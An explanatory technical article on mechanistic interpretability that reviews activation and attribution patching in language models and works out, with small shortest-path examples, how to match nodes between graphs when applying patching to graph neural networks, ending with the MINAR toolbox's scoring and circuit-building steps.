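# Circuit analysis on graph inputs: what replaces token positions and prompt pairs

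## Circuit analysis, and what token positions do in it

Circuit analysis is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers treat a network as a large diagram of small computations that feed into one another, and look for a *circuit*, a small part of the diagram that suffices for a given behaviour. Most of this work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. A few researchers have begun applying the same methods to networks whose input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. The methods have to be adapted because experimenters rely on the order of words at almost every step, often without mentioning it, and the nodes of a graph have no order.

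Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual steps of a circuit analysis. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a number that measures it. They decide whether to divide the model into units as large as whole layers or as small as single neurons, and whether to have a separate unit for each token position. Then they run a long series of interventions to remove the parts the behaviour does not need.

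A language model splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token has its own vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to it. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron works on each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into *logits*, one score for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, the model in most of the examples below, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

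### Patching one pair of prompts

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. After "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, pairs this prompt with another in which Mary gives the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". Each prompt has 15 tokens, including a start-of-text marker, and the two differ only in the 11th, where a name is repeated.

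Take the first prompt as the clean one and the second as the corrupted one. *Activation patching* means copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another run and measuring the change in output:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its internal activations. Record the metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The tutorial gives 3.337.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations too. The model now favours "John" by 3.202, so the metric stands at −3.202.
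3. Run the corrupted prompt again. At one chosen place, say the residual stream entering layer 5 at token 11, overwrite the activation with the one from step 1. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and read off the metric.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other place of interest.

The run that supplies the activation is the *donor run*, and the run that receives it is the *recipient run*. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the result so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer:

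$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With the tutorial's numbers, the denominator is 6.539. A score near one half is somewhat suspect on this scale, because a patch that merely broke the model and left both names with equal logits would move the metric from −3.202 to 0, giving a score of 0.49. Nanda warns of exactly this case in *Attribution Patching*.

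Nanda also patched the residual stream at every layer and every token for nearly the same pair of prompts. In the early layers, only a patch at the second name restored "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8 the effect moved to the last token and stayed there; no token in between carried it. Wang and colleagues had traced the heads responsible. Some heads respond to the repetition at the second "John". Others, at the last token, read from the second "John" and steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, also at the last token, copies the name that remains. The circuit has 26 heads, but the unit of the explanation is a head at a particular token position, and Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of all such pairs.

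Patching can also run in the other direction, with the corrupted run as donor and the clean run as recipient, to find patches that destroy the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch that restores the answer identifies an activation that was sufficient to bring it back, whereas a patch that destroys the answer identifies one that the model needed. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, while corrupting either one breaks the answer. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works. Wang and colleagues found cases of this second kind in GPT-2 small, where backup heads start copying the right name only after a researcher knocks out the heads that normally do so.

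In both directions, the experiment detects only what differs between the two prompts. The pair above cannot show how the model works out that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" would instead test how the model responds to the presence of a repeated name. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a token for a similar one with adding random noise to its vector, and the two methods identified different heads. They recommend swaps because they found tentative evidence that noise pushes the model into internal states that ordinary text does not produce.

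### A first-order approximation

A sweep like Nanda's needs a forward pass for every place tested. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), this takes on the order of $nk$ forward passes for $n$ data points and $k$ components. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces the sweep with an estimate from gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the idea to the links between components and named the result *edge attribution patching*. An "edge" in that name is a link from the output of one component to the input of another. It is called a "connection" here to distinguish it from an edge of the input graph.

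Write $e_{\text{don}}$ and $e_{\text{rec}}$ for the activation that a connection carries in the donor run and in the recipient run, and $M$ for the metric. Then

$$M(\text{recipient run with } e_{\text{don}}) - M(\text{recipient run}) \;\approx\; (e_{\text{don}} - e_{\text{rec}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e = e_{\text{rec}}}$$

The left side is the true effect of the patch. The right side is the change the patch would make to the activation, multiplied by the gradient of the metric at the starting point. Syed and colleagues patch into the clean run, so they compute the gradient on the clean prompt, while Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run and computes it on the corrupted prompt.

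The method takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass through the recipient run, however many connections the model has. Syed and colleagues explain that one backward pass is enough because a component's input is the sum of what earlier components have written to the residual stream. The gradient with respect to any term of a sum equals the gradient with respect to the sum, so all connections into the same input share one gradient, which an ordinary backward pass computes. Nanda estimates that the method reduces computation about 30,000-fold when measuring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

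The estimates are less accurate than real patching. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that they fit the true patching effects weakly, with an R² of 0.27, and were about twice too large. The estimates worked better as a ranking, and on two of three tasks they recovered previously published circuits more successfully than the slower search of Conmy and colleagues. The method fails where the gradient is zero. This happens if the metric is a distance from the unpatched model's output, because that distance is at its minimum before any patch. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two further classes of failure, in which components that matter receive scores near zero. Nanda recommends using the scores as a shortlist and checking the top of it with real patching.

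### Three uses of the token index

In all of these experiments the phrase "token 11" looks like a mere coordinate. Experimenters in fact use it for three separate things.

Circuit analysis uses token positions to specify which of a head's outputs to overwrite, since a head produces one at every token. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* therefore iterates over indices such as layer, position and head. If a connection's scores are instead summed over tokens, positive and negative scores can cancel, leaving a total near zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* by ranking connections for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, once with cancellation allowed and once with it prevented. The top 1% of the two rankings differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for rankings made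 by the same method on different subsets of the data.

The index also matches positions between the two runs. The TransformerLens function that overwrites activations takes a single index and uses it both to read from the stored clean activations and to write to the corrupted ones. This works because the prompts are designed to line up token by token. Zhang and Nanda swap tokens only for replacements of equal length, and the tutorial uses only names that are single tokens. If the clean prompt had one more word before the comma, its token 11 would be the comma, and the experimenter would copy the comma's activation onto a name's position.

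Finally, the index lets researchers average results over many pairs of prompts, which helps because a single pair is noisy. Averaging the results for token 11 over hundreds of pairs makes sense only if token 11 has the same role in all of them. Haklay and colleagues call such data fully position-aligned. Their example is sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", in which every position has a fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, and the grammatical role of a given position varies between them, so they computed mean activations separately for each template. They describe their circuit by roles that all the templates share, including the first and second mention of the subject and the end of the prompt. For prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues label spans of tokens by role instead.

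When prompts share a template, the token position identifies where to patch, which activations correspond across prompts, and which values to average together. Graphs have no single number that serves all three purposes, but patching does not require one.

### Graphs and relabelling

A graph consists of a set $V$ of $n$ nodes and a set $E$ of edges, each joining two nodes. Before a computer can process the graph, somebody has to number the nodes from 1 to $n$. Two matrices then represent the graph. The *adjacency matrix* $A$ has $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Row $i$ of the node matrix $X$ lists the features of node $i$.

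The numbering is arbitrary. *Relabelling* means renumbering the nodes without changing which nodes are connected. In matrix form, it replaces $A$ by $PAP^{\top}$ and $X$ by $PX$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Take three towns along one road, with town 2 in the middle, and exchange the numbers 2 and 3:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad PAP^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

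The matrices differ, but the road is the same. The middle town, with its two neighbours, has moved from row 2 to row 3.

A graph network's answer should not depend on this choice. If the network gives one output $f$ for the whole graph, such as whether the graph is connected, it should be *permutation invariant*, meaning that relabelling the nodes leaves the output unchanged, so $f(PAP^{\top}, PX) = f(A, X)$. If it gives an output for every node, such as each town's distance from a depot, it should be *permutation equivariant*, meaning that relabelling the nodes relabels their outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, so $F(PAP^{\top}, PX) = P\,F(A, X)$.

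Most graph networks achieve this through *message passing*, in which each node combines its own state with messages from its neighbours. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, who adapted attribution patching to such networks, write one layer in essentially this form:

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = f_{\text{up}}\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{msg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell)}, a_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

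Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the state of node $v$ at layer $\ell$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $a_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as its length. $\bigoplus$ is an operation whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs, such as a sum, a mean or a minimum. The functions $f_{\text{msg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are the same at every node. Equivariance follows from these two properties. For example, if the three towns have the values 5, 1 and 2, and each adds its neighbours' values to its own, the result is 6, 8 and 3. If the second and third towns swap places in the numbering, the input becomes 5, 2, 1 and the result becomes 6, 3, 8, which is the old result in the new order.

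Since all nodes share the same functions, each neuron has a separate activation at every node, as He and colleagues point out. Patching one of those activations therefore requires specifying the node, just as patching an attention head requires specifying the token position.

A *graph transformer* uses attention instead, and usually lets every node attend to every other. If $H$ is the matrix of node states, one attention head computes

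$$\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + B\Big)V, \qquad Q = HW_Q,\quad K = HW_K,\quad V = HW_V$$

where the $W$ matrices hold learned weights, $d$ is the length of each row of $Q$ and $K$, $V$ now denotes the value vectors rather than the node set, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. The matrix $B$ depends on the graph; its entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ might reflect the distance between them. Without $B$ the formula contains no trace of the edges, so designers must supply them through $B$, through extra node features computed from the graph, or by restricting which nodes may attend to which. Relabelling turns $H$ into $PH$ and $B$ into $PBP^{\top}$. The whole matrix of scores then changes from $S$ to $PSP^{\top}$, the row-by-row softmax preserves that form, and multiplying by $PV$ gives the old output in the new order, because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity.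 The layer is equivariant as long as whatever the designer adds also follows the relabelling.

GPT-2 small uses the same attention formula but is not equivariant. Wang and colleagues describe its input as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A language model therefore uses each token's position in its computation, whereas neither of the two graph layers above uses row numbers.

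### Row 3 of a node matrix

Token 3 in the tutorial's prompts is always the first name in the sentence, whether that is "John", "Tom" or "Martin", because every template has it in that position. Row 3 of a node matrix, by contrast, is whichever node the data file happens to list third.

Within a single run, the row number still works as an address, because row 3 picks out one vector that an experimenter can overwrite. Across two runs, the same row number can refer to different nodes. Suppose the donor is the three towns in their original numbering and the recipient is the same towns with 2 and 3 exchanged. Both are the same graph, so a correct patch between them should have no effect. After the layer worked out above, however, row 3 of the donor holds 3, the value of a town at the end of the road, and row 3 of the recipient holds 8, the value of the town in the middle. Copying row 3 to row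 3 replaces 8 with 3, which will in general change the output. The experimenter would then credit the component with an effect that comes entirely from the numbering. This follows from the definition of equivariance alone. Matching by row number is safe only if both runs use the same numbering of the same nodes, as in the work of He and colleagues, who change the features of a graph but not its nodes or edges.

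Averaging activations by row has the same problem. Suppose every graph in a data set has 20 nodes, numbered at random. Row 3 is then equally likely to be any node of its graph, and so is row 17. Over many graphs, the mean activations in both rows converge to the mean over all nodes.

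## Matching nodes between two graphs

To patch between two graphs, an experimenter has to state which node of one counts as which node of the other. A *node correspondence* is a map $\pi$ that records this: for each node $v$ of the recipient graph, $\pi(v)$ is the node of the donor graph that counts as the same node. A patch at layer $\ell$ replaces the state of $v$ in the recipient run with the state of $\pi(v)$ in the donor run,

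$$h_v^{(\ell),\,\text{rec}} \;\leftarrow\; h_{\pi(v)}^{(\ell),\,\text{don}} \qquad \text{for every } v \text{ in a chosen set } S,$$

and the network then computes its remaining layers on the recipient graph as usual. In the indirect-object prompts, $\pi$ maps token 11 to token 11, so nobody needs to write it down.

The first-order estimate changes in the same way, with $h_{\pi(v)}^{\text{don}} - h_v^{\text{rec}}$ as the change in activation. Some activations belong to a pair of nodes, such as the message from $u$ to $v$. Its counterpart is the message from $\pi(u)$ to $\pi(v)$, which exists only if the donor graph has that edge. The formula does not require $\pi$ to be one-to-one, so two recipient nodes may take their states from the same donor node. If $\pi$ is one-to-one and covers all the donor's nodes, its inverse can be used to patch in the opposite direction.

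He et al. change only features, so they need no explicit $\pi$, though they mention changing edges as an option for tasks that depend only on structure.

### A shortest-path example

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance of every node from a source $s$ by repeating one update:

$$d_v \;\leftarrow\; \min\Big(d_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} (d_u + w_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. A node keeps its current estimate unless a route through a neighbour is shorter. This is message passing with minimum aggregation, and He and colleagues trained a two-layer network to imitate two such steps. As in their setup, the source starts at 0 and every other node starts at 1000, which is larger than any path length. The example uses the exact update instead of a trained network so that the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. It illustrates the bookkeeping and is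 not evidence about any real network.

The clean graph has two routes from $s$ to a target $t$. The edges $s$–$a$ and $a$–$t$ each have length 1, $s$–$b$ has length 2, and $b$–$t$ has length 3. The corrupted graph is the same except that $s$–$a$ has length 9.

| Run | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, after step 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1000 |
| Clean, after step 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted, after step 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1000 |
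| Corrupted, after step 2 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 5 |

In the clean run, the shortest path to $t$ goes through $a$ and has length 2. In the corrupted run, the path through $a$ has length 10, so the shortest path goes through $b$ instead and has length 5. If we patch the corrupted run after step 1, copying in the clean state of $a$ gives $t$ the value $\min(1000,\ 1+1,\ 2+3) = 2$, which restores the clean answer. Copying in the clean state of $b$ leaves the distance at 5, because $b$ holds 2 in both runs. The rescaled measure is therefore 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

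Now suppose the data file lists the clean graph in the order $s, a, b, t$ and the corrupted graph in the order $s, b, a, t$. If nodes are matched by row number, patching row 2 writes $a$'s clean state, 1, into $b$, and the distance to $t$ becomes $\min(1000,\ 9+1,\ 1+3) = 4$. Patching row 3 writes $b$'s clean state, 2, into $a$, and the distance becomes $\min(1000,\ 2+1,\ 2+3) = 3$. The scores are $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}$, respectively.

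These look like partial effects, and they add up to 1. Someone who reads the rows in the clean graph's order would conclude that both nodes contribute and that $b$ matters twice as much as $a$. No error appears, because every row has the right length and every value is a plausible distance.

### Why the numbering drops out

With the correspondence written out, the numbering of either graph no longer matters. Let $\sigma$ renumber the recipient graph, so that node $v$ becomes node $\sigma(v)$, and let $\tau$ renumber the donor graph. The nodes that used to correspond, $v$ and $\pi(v)$, now have the numbers $\sigma(v)$ and $\tau(\pi(v))$. The map that sends one to the other is

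$$\pi' = \tau\,\pi\,\sigma^{-1},$$

read from right to left: recover the old number in the recipient, apply the old map, then look up the new number in the donor.

For an equivariant network, patching the renumbered graphs with $\pi'$ gives the same result as patching the original graphs with $\pi$. To prove it, mark the states in the renumbered runs with a hat. Equivariance of the first $\ell$ layers means that $\hat h_{\sigma(v)}^{\text{rec}} = h_v^{\text{rec}}$ and $\hat h_{\tau(w)}^{\text{don}} = h_w^{\text{don}}$. At the patched node $\sigma(v)$, the experimenter therefore writes

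$$\hat h^{\text{don}}_{\pi'(\sigma(v))} = \hat h^{\text{don}}_{\tau(\pi(v))} = h^{\text{don}}_{\pi(v)},$$

the same vector as before. The unpatched nodes keep their old vectors too. So the patched states are the old ones with their rows reordered by $\sigma$, and the remaining layers, which are also equivariant, pass this reordering on to the output. An output for the whole graph stays the same, and the output that belonged to node $t$ now stands at node $\sigma(t)$.

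Because the patch cuts the network at layer $\ell$, the proof requires the part before the cut and the part after it to each be equivariant; end-to-end equivariance is not enough. The proof also holds for every correspondence $\pi$, including bad ones, so it can't be used to choose among them.

In the example, $\sigma$ exchanges rows 2 and 3 of the corrupted graph, $\tau$ changes nothing, and the original $\pi$ is the identity. Then $\pi' = \sigma^{-1}$, which also exchanges 2 and 3. Row 3 of the recipient now takes its state from row 2 of the donor. Both rows are $a$, and the distance returns to 2.

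### Interchangeable nodes

An *automorphism* is a relabelling that maps a graph, with its features, onto itself. On a road with three identical towns, exchanging the two end towns is an automorphism. It leaves both matrices as they were, so $PAP^{\top} = A$ and $PX = X$, and equivariance then gives

$$F(A, X) = F(PAP^{\top}, PX) = P\,F(A, X).$$

An automorphism permutes the rows of the output without changing it, so any two nodes that it exchanges have equal states. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) proves this for nodes and for pairs of nodes. According to *Pard* (2024), it holds for any equivariant network, however powerful. Both papers study networks that generate graphs, where the equality is a problem because the network cannot treat two such nodes differently.

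When two donor nodes are interchangeable, the experimenter can patch from either. If $\alpha$ is an automorphism of the donor graph, the donor states of $\alpha(\pi(v))$ and $\pi(v)$ are equal, so the maps $\alpha\pi$ and $\pi$ produce the same patch.

The automorphism has to preserve features as well as edges. Exchanging $a$ and $b$ in the four-node graph would be an automorphism if the edges had no lengths, but with the lengths given above it is not, and the states 1 and 2 differ accordingly. In a second case study by He and colleagues, on seven graph algorithms, every node has a position, and the positions are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so no two nodes are interchangeable, however symmetric the edges are.

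Automorphisms of the recipient graph do not give the same freedom. Suppose $\beta$ is one, and the experimenter writes a vector into $\beta(v)$ instead of $v$. By the relabelling proof, this leaves a whole-graph output unchanged but permutes the outputs of individual nodes by $\beta$. So if the metric is computed from the output at one end of the three-town road, overwriting that end is a different experiment from overwriting the other end.

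An activation that belongs to a pair of nodes can safely replace another pair's activation only if a single automorphism maps both nodes of one pair to the other. In a ring of six identical nodes, every node is interchangeable with every other, but a pair two steps apart is not interchangeable with a pair three steps apart, and an attention score that depends on distance will differ between them. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* gives a similar example in which edge representations built only from node states fail to distinguish such pairs, and the resulting policy has larger errors for some graphs unless the representations include shortest-path lengths.

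Nodes can also have equal states without any automorphism. In the message-passing form given earlier, a node's state after $\ell$ layers depends only on what lies within $\ell$ steps of it. *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs* (2026) relies on this kind of locality in a proof. Patching $b$ did nothing because the altered edge $s$–$a$ is not within one step of it. More generally, if two graphs differ by a local edit, a patch at layer $\ell$ can have an effect only at nodes within $\ell$ steps of the edit. All other nodes hold the same state in both runs, so the experimenter can skip them.

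### Added and missing nodes

If the two graphs have different numbers of nodes, some nodes have no counterpart. The correspondence is then a *partial map*, defined on only some of the recipient's nodes, and we can patch only those. But the computation of interest may run through the unmatched nodes.

In one example, the recipient is the corrupted graph above, with a distance of 5. The donor is the same graph with one more node $c$, joined to $s$ and $t$ by edges of length 1, which reduces the distance to 2. After step 1, the four matched nodes have the states 0, 9, 2 and 1000 in both runs, so patching any or all of them at this step leaves the recipient's distance at 5. Only the state of $c$ reflects the shortcut, and $\pi$ does not cover $c$.

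Adding an isolated copy of $c$ to the recipient makes the node sets match, and the patch can then write $c$'s donor state, 1, into the copy. In a message-passing network, that value never reaches $t$ because the copy has no edges, so the distance stays at 5. In a graph transformer where every node attends to every other, the value would reach $t$, but the extra node may change the output even before patching because it takes a share of the attention. The extra node would also shift any output that averages over all nodes. Joining the copy to $s$ and $t$ would rebuild the donor graph.

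A recipient node without a counterpart is easier to handle, since the experimenter can leave it unchanged. The experimenter can also overwrite its state with zeros or an average, but the network may never produce such a value on a real graph. Zhang and Nanda raised the same objection to using noise.

### Graphs with no shared history

Two molecules from a data set, or two unrelated road networks, come with no correspondence between their nodes, so an algorithm has to construct one. This problem is called *graph matching*, which Tüzen, Langseth and Nørvåg (2026), in *Scaling Graph Similarity Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, define as finding an optimal node-to-node correspondence between two graphs. One common criterion is the *graph edit distance*, the smallest number of edits needed to turn one graph into a copy of the other, where an edit inserts or deletes a node or an edge, or changes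 a node's label.

Bülte, Mayer and Müller (2026), in *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem*, use a definition closer to the needs of patching. For two graphs with equally many nodes, every one-to-one map $\pi$ has a cost

$$c(\pi) = \sum_{v} c_V\big(v, \pi(v)\big) + \sum_{\{u,v\}} c_E\big(\{u,v\}, \{\pi(u), \pi(v)\}\big),$$

where $c_V$ is the cost of turning one node into the other and $c_E$ does the same for each pair of nodes, including the cost of deleting or inserting an edge that only one of the graphs has. The edit distance is the smallest cost over all maps, and a map that attains it is a node correspondence. If the graphs differ in size, the map covers only some of the nodes, and each unmatched node adds the cost of a deletion or an insertion. The definition by maps agrees with the definition by edits as long as the elementary costs satisfy the properties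 of a metric.

The map with the smallest total difference in edge lengths may not be the correct one. In the four-node example, suppose we add up the differences in length between paired edges, counting a missing edge as length 0. The true correspondence between the clean and corrupted graphs has a total difference of 8, since only $s$–$a$ differs. A second map, which exchanges $s$ with $b$ and $a$ with $t$, also has a total of 8, because it pairs lengths 1 and 3, 1 and 1, 3 and 9, and 2 and 2. The other 22 maps have larger totals. Under the second map, patching $a$ after step 1 copies in the 1000 from $t$, and the distance stays at 5. Patching $b$ copies in the source's 0 and gives a distance of 3. The patching scores would be 0 for $a$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}$ for $b$, when the correct scores are 1 and 0.

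The experimenter can rule out the false solution by using matches that are already known. Bülte and colleagues define a restricted edit distance, which fixes part of the map in advance and searches only over the rest. Fixing $s$ to $s$ and $t$ to $t$ leaves only the true map, with an edit cost of 8, and the map that swaps $a$ and $b$, with an edit cost of 12. A high edit cost for matching a source to a non-source node would also exclude the false solution.

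Software defaults can make the ambiguity worse. The *optimal_edit_paths* function in NetworkX, a Python graph library, returns all solutions with the minimum edit distance, but it ignores node and edge attributes unless the caller supplies a way to compare them. By default, it would treat the clean and corrupted four-node graphs as identical and return eight maps with edit distance 0, one for each symmetry of a square.

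The function's own example goes from a ring of four nodes to a wheel, which is the same ring plus a hub joined to every node on it. There are 40 solutions with an edit cost of 5. By a hand count, 8 of them place the ring on the wheel's rim, and 32 send one ring node to the hub and the other three to the rim. If the wheel is the donor and its nodes have no features, the four rim nodes are interchangeable and have equal states. The 40 maps then produce only five different patches of the whole ring. In one, no ring node receives the hub's state, and in each of the other four, a different ring node does. Accounting for automorphisms therefore removes most of the ambiguity, but the choice between hub and rim remains because both have the same edit cost. An experimenter could run all five patches and report the spread of results. *DiffGED* (2025), a learned method, generates several candidate matchings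 in parallel, partly because a pair of graphs can have several quite different optimal solutions. It then keeps only the cheapest, so an experimenter would miss a tie unless they looked at the other candidates.

Edit distance is also NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm solves all cases in time polynomial in the number of nodes. Bülte and colleagues note that this holds even when both graphs are trees. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a fixed factor either, unless one exists for deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling. Bülte and colleagues cite tree searches that handle benchmark graphs of about 50 nodes and integer programs that reach 100, so the 2020 estimate repeated by Tüzen and colleagues, that exact computation is infeasible beyond 16 nodes, seems too pessimistic for current solvers. The algorithm Bülte and colleagues propose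 takes roughly $4^n$ time on planar graphs and some other classes, compared with $n!$ for trying every map. For 20 nodes, that is about $10^{12}$ against $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, ignoring polynomial factors.

For larger graphs, researchers train networks to predict a matching. These methods compute a table with an entry for every pairing of a node in one graph with a node in the other. Tüzen and colleagues explain that the edits recovered from this table give only an upper bound on the true distance. Their own method instead reduces each graph to a single vector and compares the vectors, so it can score the similarity of graphs with more than 150,000 nodes. However, it can't be used for patching, which requires a matching between nodes.

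Even an exact solution is optimal only for the chosen costs, and the nodes it pairs may not serve the same function in the network's computation. A weak patching effect between unrelated graphs might therefore mean that the component does not matter or that the matching is wrong. It is safer to make one graph by editing the other while keeping its nodes, so that $\pi$ is known, or to group nodes by role instead of matching them individually. With an edited pair, the experimenter should keep the original correspondence even if an algorithm finds another map of equal or lower cost.

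### The relabelling check

The relabelling proof doubles as a test that any patching code for an equivariant network should pass:

1. Run the patch on the graphs as stored and record the metric.
2. Draw two random relabellings, $\sigma$ for the recipient and $\tau$ for the donor, independently of each other. Apply them to everything attached to a node: feature rows, both ends of every edge, source marks and positions.
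3. Replace $\pi$ by $\tau\pi\sigma^{-1}$ and each patched node $v$ by $\sigma(v)$. If the metric reads a particular node $t$, read $\sigma(t)$.
4. Run the patch again. The metric should agree with the first value up to rounding error.

The two relabellings have to be independent. If two graphs start in the same order and the same $\sigma$ renumbers both, their rows still correspond, so code that wrongly matches nodes by row number passes the test. In the four-node example, the fault appeared only because the order changed in just one graph.

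Rounding error is unavoidable because a computer can get a slightly different sum when it adds the same numbers in a different order. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) ran a comparable check on two ways of removing an edge that must give the same output in one type of graph network. The outputs agreed to within $10^{-5}$ in all nine control cases, which seems a reasonable tolerance here too. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) offers a precedent for the number of repetitions. It used ten random relabellings to test how much language models' answers about graphs depend on the node numbering.

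It helps to run the check first without a patch. If the outputs already change, either the network is not equivariant or step 2 did not move everything with the nodes. A common reason for a lack of equivariance would be node features taken from eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary. As an example of a problem with step 2, if the code recomputes each node's position from its row number, the position stays with the row when the node moves. If only the patched outputs differ, the fault is probably in the handling of $\pi$.

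A wrong correspondence also passes the check, because relabelling the nodes preserves the wrong pairs. The false map that exchanged $s$ with $b$ and $a$ with $t$ would give scores of 0 and $\tfrac{2}{3}$ under every numbering. A second test catches some of these errors. It uses a renumbered copy of the recipient graph as the donor, and the matching procedure has to find $\pi$ without access to the renumbering. No patch should then have an effect, so any effect means that the procedure has paired nodes with different states.

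## Changing features while the edges stay fixed

MINAR, a toolbox that He and colleagues released in February 2026, avoids the matching problem by changing only features. They say that, to their knowledge, it is the first attempt at automated circuit discovery in graph networks. The name stands for Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning. Neural algorithmic reasoning tries to train networks to carry out classical algorithms such as Bellman–Ford. It suits circuit analysis because researchers can say in advance what a correct computation would look like.

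Edge lengths count as features here. A corruption may set a length to zero, but the edge stays in the graph and still carries a message.

### One score per connection

He and colleagues treat single neurons as the units of the network, so each connection is one weight. Since a neuron has a separate activation at every node, a full diagram of the computation on a 200-node graph would need 200 copies of each neuron, and a 50-node graph would need a different diagram. To get one circuit for graphs of any size, they keep a single copy of each neuron and average its scores over the nodes. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit a search finds depends on how researchers define the computation graph, so this choice helps determine which circuit they find.

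For a clean graph $G$ and a corrupted graph $G'$, the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ receives the score

$$\text{score}_{ij}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\, \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\big).$$

Here $z_i^{\,v}$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are the activations of neuron $i$ at node $v$ in the clean and corrupted runs, $\psi_j$ is neuron $j$, and $\Phi_v$ is the network's output at $v$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the outputs on the two graphs are. Since these outputs normally differ, the gradient at the clean run is not zero, as it would be if the metric were a distance from the unpatched output. MINAR averages over all pairs of graphs before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores from different nodes can cancel, as they can across token positions.

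Anyone implementing the formula has to settle two details. First, the formula pairs the activation at $v$ with the output at $v$, but in a two-layer network the state of $v$ after the first layer also affects its neighbours' outputs. A backward pass from the loss summed over all nodes would include those effects. Second, the printed formula omits the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, which multiplies a change in $i$ before it reaches $j$.

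MINAR also offers a variant with *integrated gradients*. Instead of computing the gradient at one input, it averages the gradients at $m$ inputs on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean features:

$$X_k = X' + \frac{k}{m}(X - X'), \qquad k = 1, \dots, m,$$

and likewise for the edge features. He and colleagues use $m = 20$, which makes the method about 20 times slower.

The four-node graph from the previous section gives a case where the variant helps, again with the exact Bellman–Ford update in place of a trained network. In the corruption that He and colleagues use for shortest paths, the source starts at 1000, every other node starts at 0, and all edge lengths are 0. After one step, every node in the corrupted run holds 0, while $t$ in the clean run still holds 1000. Copying the corrupted state of $t$ into the clean run changes $t$'s final distance from 2 to 0. But the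 plain score for this state is zero, because the minimum in the clean run comes from the route through $a$, and lowering $t$'s own value slightly from 1000 would not change it, so the gradient is zero. In the first 10 of the 20 interpolated inputs, $t$'s own value is the smallest candidate and the gradient is 1, so the averaged score is not zero.

However, the interpolated inputs are strange. Halfway along the line, every node holds 500, including the source, so the graph no longer has a source. Both graphs must also have the same edges, because a message-passing network either includes a neighbour in the minimum or leaves it out, with no input in between.

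### Building a connected circuit

The highest-scoring connections may not form a working network. Some neurons may have no path from an input or to an output, and earlier methods had to prune these pieces afterwards. He et al. build the circuit from complete paths. They go through the connections in descending order of score and, for each one not yet in the circuit, add the input-to-output path through it with the largest total score. They stop after adding $K$ paths, so the circuit may contain more than $K$ connections.

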